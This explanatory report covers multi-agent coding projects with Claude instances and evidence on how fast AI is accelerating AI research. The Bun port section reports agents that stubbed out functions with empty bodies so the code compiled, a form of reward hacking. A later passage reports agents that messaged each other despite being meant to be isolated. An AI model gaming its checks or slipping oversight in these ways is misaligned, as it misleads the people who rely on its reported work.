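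The coordinator is a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the system ignores the text it writes. Instead, a small added layer reads the model's internal state and produces ten scores, seven for choosing a model and three for choosing a role. Training adjusts fewer than 20,000 parameters. Reinforcement learning gave poor results because each parameter has only a slight effect on whether the final answer is right, so the researchers used an evolutionary method. It creates about 32 slightly different versions of the coordinator, runs each on 16 problems, combines the most successful ones into a new starting point and repeats. Training took between 1,500 and 40,000 runs in total.

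TRINITY beat each of its three strongest members on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and coding, even when those models had five times the usual token limit to match its five turns. On the mathematics test, it made about 12% fewer errors than the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the larger limit. It beat every individual member on four benchmarks it had not trained on, including AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. On recent programming problems, it solved 86.2% with one attempt at each, a record at the time.

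These comparisons are fairer than most, but the main ones limited each model to 4,096 tokens per call and the lowest reasoning effort. Models like GPT-5 do much better when they can reason at length, so the results show that coordination helps when each call must be short, but not that TRINITY would beat one of its members running at full effort.

The researchers also counted the problems that at least one of the models could solve alone, which is the most a coordinator could solve by always choosing the right model. On three of the four benchmarks, TRINITY came close to this total without clearly passing it. Its gains seem to come mainly from sending each problem to a model that can already solve it, and much less from combining models to solve problems that none could solve alone.

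## Large groups of agents on real projects and AI research (2026)

The controlled comparisons of teams and single agents used tasks that take minutes or hours and come with a scoring rule. A real project can run for weeks, and its parts have to fit together. In 2026, two Anthropic engineers described software projects in which many instances of a Claude model worked in parallel for up to two weeks. Their accounts are first-hand but not independent, because Anthropic makes Claude.

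Software suits large groups of agents because a program can check much of the work. A test runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one, and a large project may have tens of thousands of tests. Every agent can run the same tests, so they act as a shared verifier, and no agent has to trust another's description of what works. The code is kept in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Agents usually edit their own copies and merge the changes back. If two agents have changed the same lines, one of them has to reconcile the versions.

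### A C compiler from sixteen instances

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, aiming for one that could build Linux, the core of many operating systems. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes a simple cycle.

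1. An instance starts with an empty context and its own copy of the code, and reads the progress notes that earlier instances left.
2. It chooses a task and claims it by adding a small text file to the repository. If two instances claim the same task, the repository rejects the second claim, and that instance has to choose again.
3. It does the work, merges the other instances' changes into its copy, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
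4. The session ends, and a script starts a new instance with an empty context.

Carlini's instances coordinated only through the code, the claims and the notes, with no orchestrator and no messages to each other. This avoided some of the handovers that had hurt teams' performance so much in controlled tests, but each new instance spent a long time working out the state of the project.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents that work unsupervised will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the wrong one. He collected existing test suites for C compilers and wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added an automatic check to block changes that did this. He also kept the test output to a few lines, to save space in the instances' contexts. An instance could spend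 hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. An instance's sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could notice when it had broken something, and the samples differed between instances, so together they covered all the tests.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each instance could fix a different one. Linux was harder because building it is a single task. All 16 instances ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 were no better than one. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established free compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the program could switch some of them back to GCC and try again. With one faulty file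 among 1,000, halving the number of possible files each time finds it in about ten builds. Different instances could then work on different files.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in computing charges. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build a working Linux for three processor families, and passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program, so at least part of the success came from a better model.

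Carlini also lists the compiler's faults. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that part. The programs it builds run more slowly than those GCC builds with all optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded, because fixes often broke something else. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do.

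The agents had no internet access, but Opus 4.6 had presumably seen open-source compilers in pretraining, so the project is better evidence of long, careful engineering than of invention. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code. According to Willison, he was generally impressed and argued that such systems automate implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. The project fits that argument, since Carlini chose the goal, some of the architecture and the tests, and found the way to divide up Linux.

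### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs software written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, joined Anthropic when the company bought Bun in December 2025. Bun consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a steady stream of crashes and leaks. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes translating the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

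Translating a program gives agents more guidance than starting a new one, because the old program defines the correct behaviour. Bun also had an unusually useful set of tests. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one operating system alone, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks.

Sumner began with about three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. A group of instances then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner read the results himself. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. One instance translated each file, two others reviewed the translation, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to look for faults. One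 reviewer found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same block of memory twice, first through Rust and later through a library.

Sumner used about 50 such workflows, with up to 64 instances working at once on four copies of the code. The first complete translation did not run, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A program sorted them by the part of Bun they came from, and the instances worked through the list much as Carlini's had worked through failing tests.

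Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the instances' output. When he found a fault, he had Claude change the workflow that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the full translation, instances sharing a copy of the code began to discard one another's unsaved work, and he banned the commands responsible. Later, some instances removed compiler errors by replacing the affected functions with empty ones, so the code compiled but didn't do what it was meant to, similar to reward hacking. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging the new version, he confirmed that every test passed on all six platforms and that the tests were actually running.

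| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | two weeks | 11 days |
| Instances at once | 16 | up to about 64 |
| Starting point | no code | 535,496 lines of Zig |
| Verifier | existing compiler tests, open-source programs, GCC | Bun's own tests, the Rust compiler, reviewing instances |
| Main human work | designing tests and dividing the work | planning, and supervising the workflows |
| Computing charges | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |

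*Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026; "RIIR" stands for "rewrite it in Rust"), a developer's blog post from four days after the merge, called the million-line change "AI slop" and argued that Bun had lost most of its users' trust. The developer conceded that it was probably too early to judge the technical decision. No person could have checked a million lines in 11 days, so Sumner instead read part of the code and confirmed that the reviewing instances caught real errors.

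By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced and his team had since fixed. All of them had passed the tests. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary operation sat inside a check that Rust removes from the version meant for users, so the fault appeared only there. Sumner also counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use reached 609 megabytes, compared with 6,745 before the port.

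These are Sumner's own figures, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) examined his own installation and found a version number newer than any regular release of Bun. An outside account, The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, puts Sumner's preparation first among the steps, and the success does not mean that a short prompt could have done the same.

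Neither project compared its group with a single agent given the same total computation, so neither can show that a group produces better code. The group clearly saved time, though, since 64 instances running for 11 days add up to almost two years of work for one instance.

Agents may also cooperate when nobody intends them to. In August 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 agents in a test had exchanged messages on their own initiative, although they were supposed to be isolated. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the finding in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

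### Agents on research questions

Self-training has mostly made small models more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes, so the boldest claims about self-improvement concern its third meaning, in which models help build their successors. Much of that work is engineering of the kind that Carlini and Sumner describe. The rest is harder to check, because researchers cannot rely on a set of tests to decide which question is worth asking or whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

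Kirgis and colleagues tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest that the agents were better at engineering than at research.

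OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is making "strong progress" towards it.

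Benchmarks are a poor guide to how much of this work models do. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and propose tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on equipment instead of staff. But outsiders can rarely collect such data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

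Anthropic released one such measure in September, an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company gathered about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and models did each kind of task, and separate instances of Claude rated the automation from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, a model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

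By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. No task reached AL5, and more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. The 26% figure depends on how Anthropic divided its work into tasks and on a model's ratings of its own product line, so it could be too high or too low. People did not necessarily check every step of the work Claude led. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and about 50 of them go to human reviewers.

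### Whether AI research has doubled its pace

A model can do a large share of research tasks while speeding up research as a whole much less than it speeds up those tasks. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on tasks that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half waiting for experiments that take as long as ever. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. A single bottleneck, such as access to computing power, may also hold up everyone at a company.

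Anthropic's safety policy therefore measures the overall pace of progress. Zinner (2026) quotes the relevant documents at length in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company still considered AI to have made its research significantly faster.

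METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published two reports in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the figures in the private version of the risk report imply an acceleration of 1.97, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

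The second report covers the period to October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's full range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes two, so the scores alone are not enough to determine whether the pace had doubled.

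| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Anthropic's AI research work led by Claude, August 2026 | about 26% | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models (self-reported) |
| Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times | Anthropic employees, in informal polls and interviews (self-reported) |
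| Research tasks of a few days, September 2026 | "intern" level reached | OpenAI (self-reported) |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, October 2026 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The first figure comes from The Decoder, which said the real productivity gain was unclear because a company can ship more code without getting more done. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence. METR's own estimate is the only one in the table from outside the companies, but it uses scores Anthropic supplied.

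METR also gave reasons its estimate might be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which reinforcement learning improves most readily, so it may exaggerate the gain on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The result also depends on which models are included. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could be explained by one large step in a single release, with no change in the underlying rate. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

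METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not account for how long it had lasted. Most of the evidence for the 80% estimate is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

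Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded from METR's public findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November, four days after her post, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that current models had reached the threshold. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. The August finding of less than a doubling was therefore out of date by November, but Anthropic had replaced it with a forecast.

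A doubled pace does not by itself mean that the process is self-sustaining. Suppose a 10% improvement in models speeds up research enough to yield a further 5%, which yields another 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to about 20% and then stop, unless people or more computing power keep adding to them. If the first 10% yielded 12%, and that yielded even more, progress would keep accelerating without outside help. In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's findings two months later don't contradict that, since researchers told METR that progress still came mainly from people working with AI assistance, not from fully autonomous work.

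METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would halt further acceleration over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident of this. The material METR could not publish included Anthropic's forecasts for its future models, on which the November decision partly rests.
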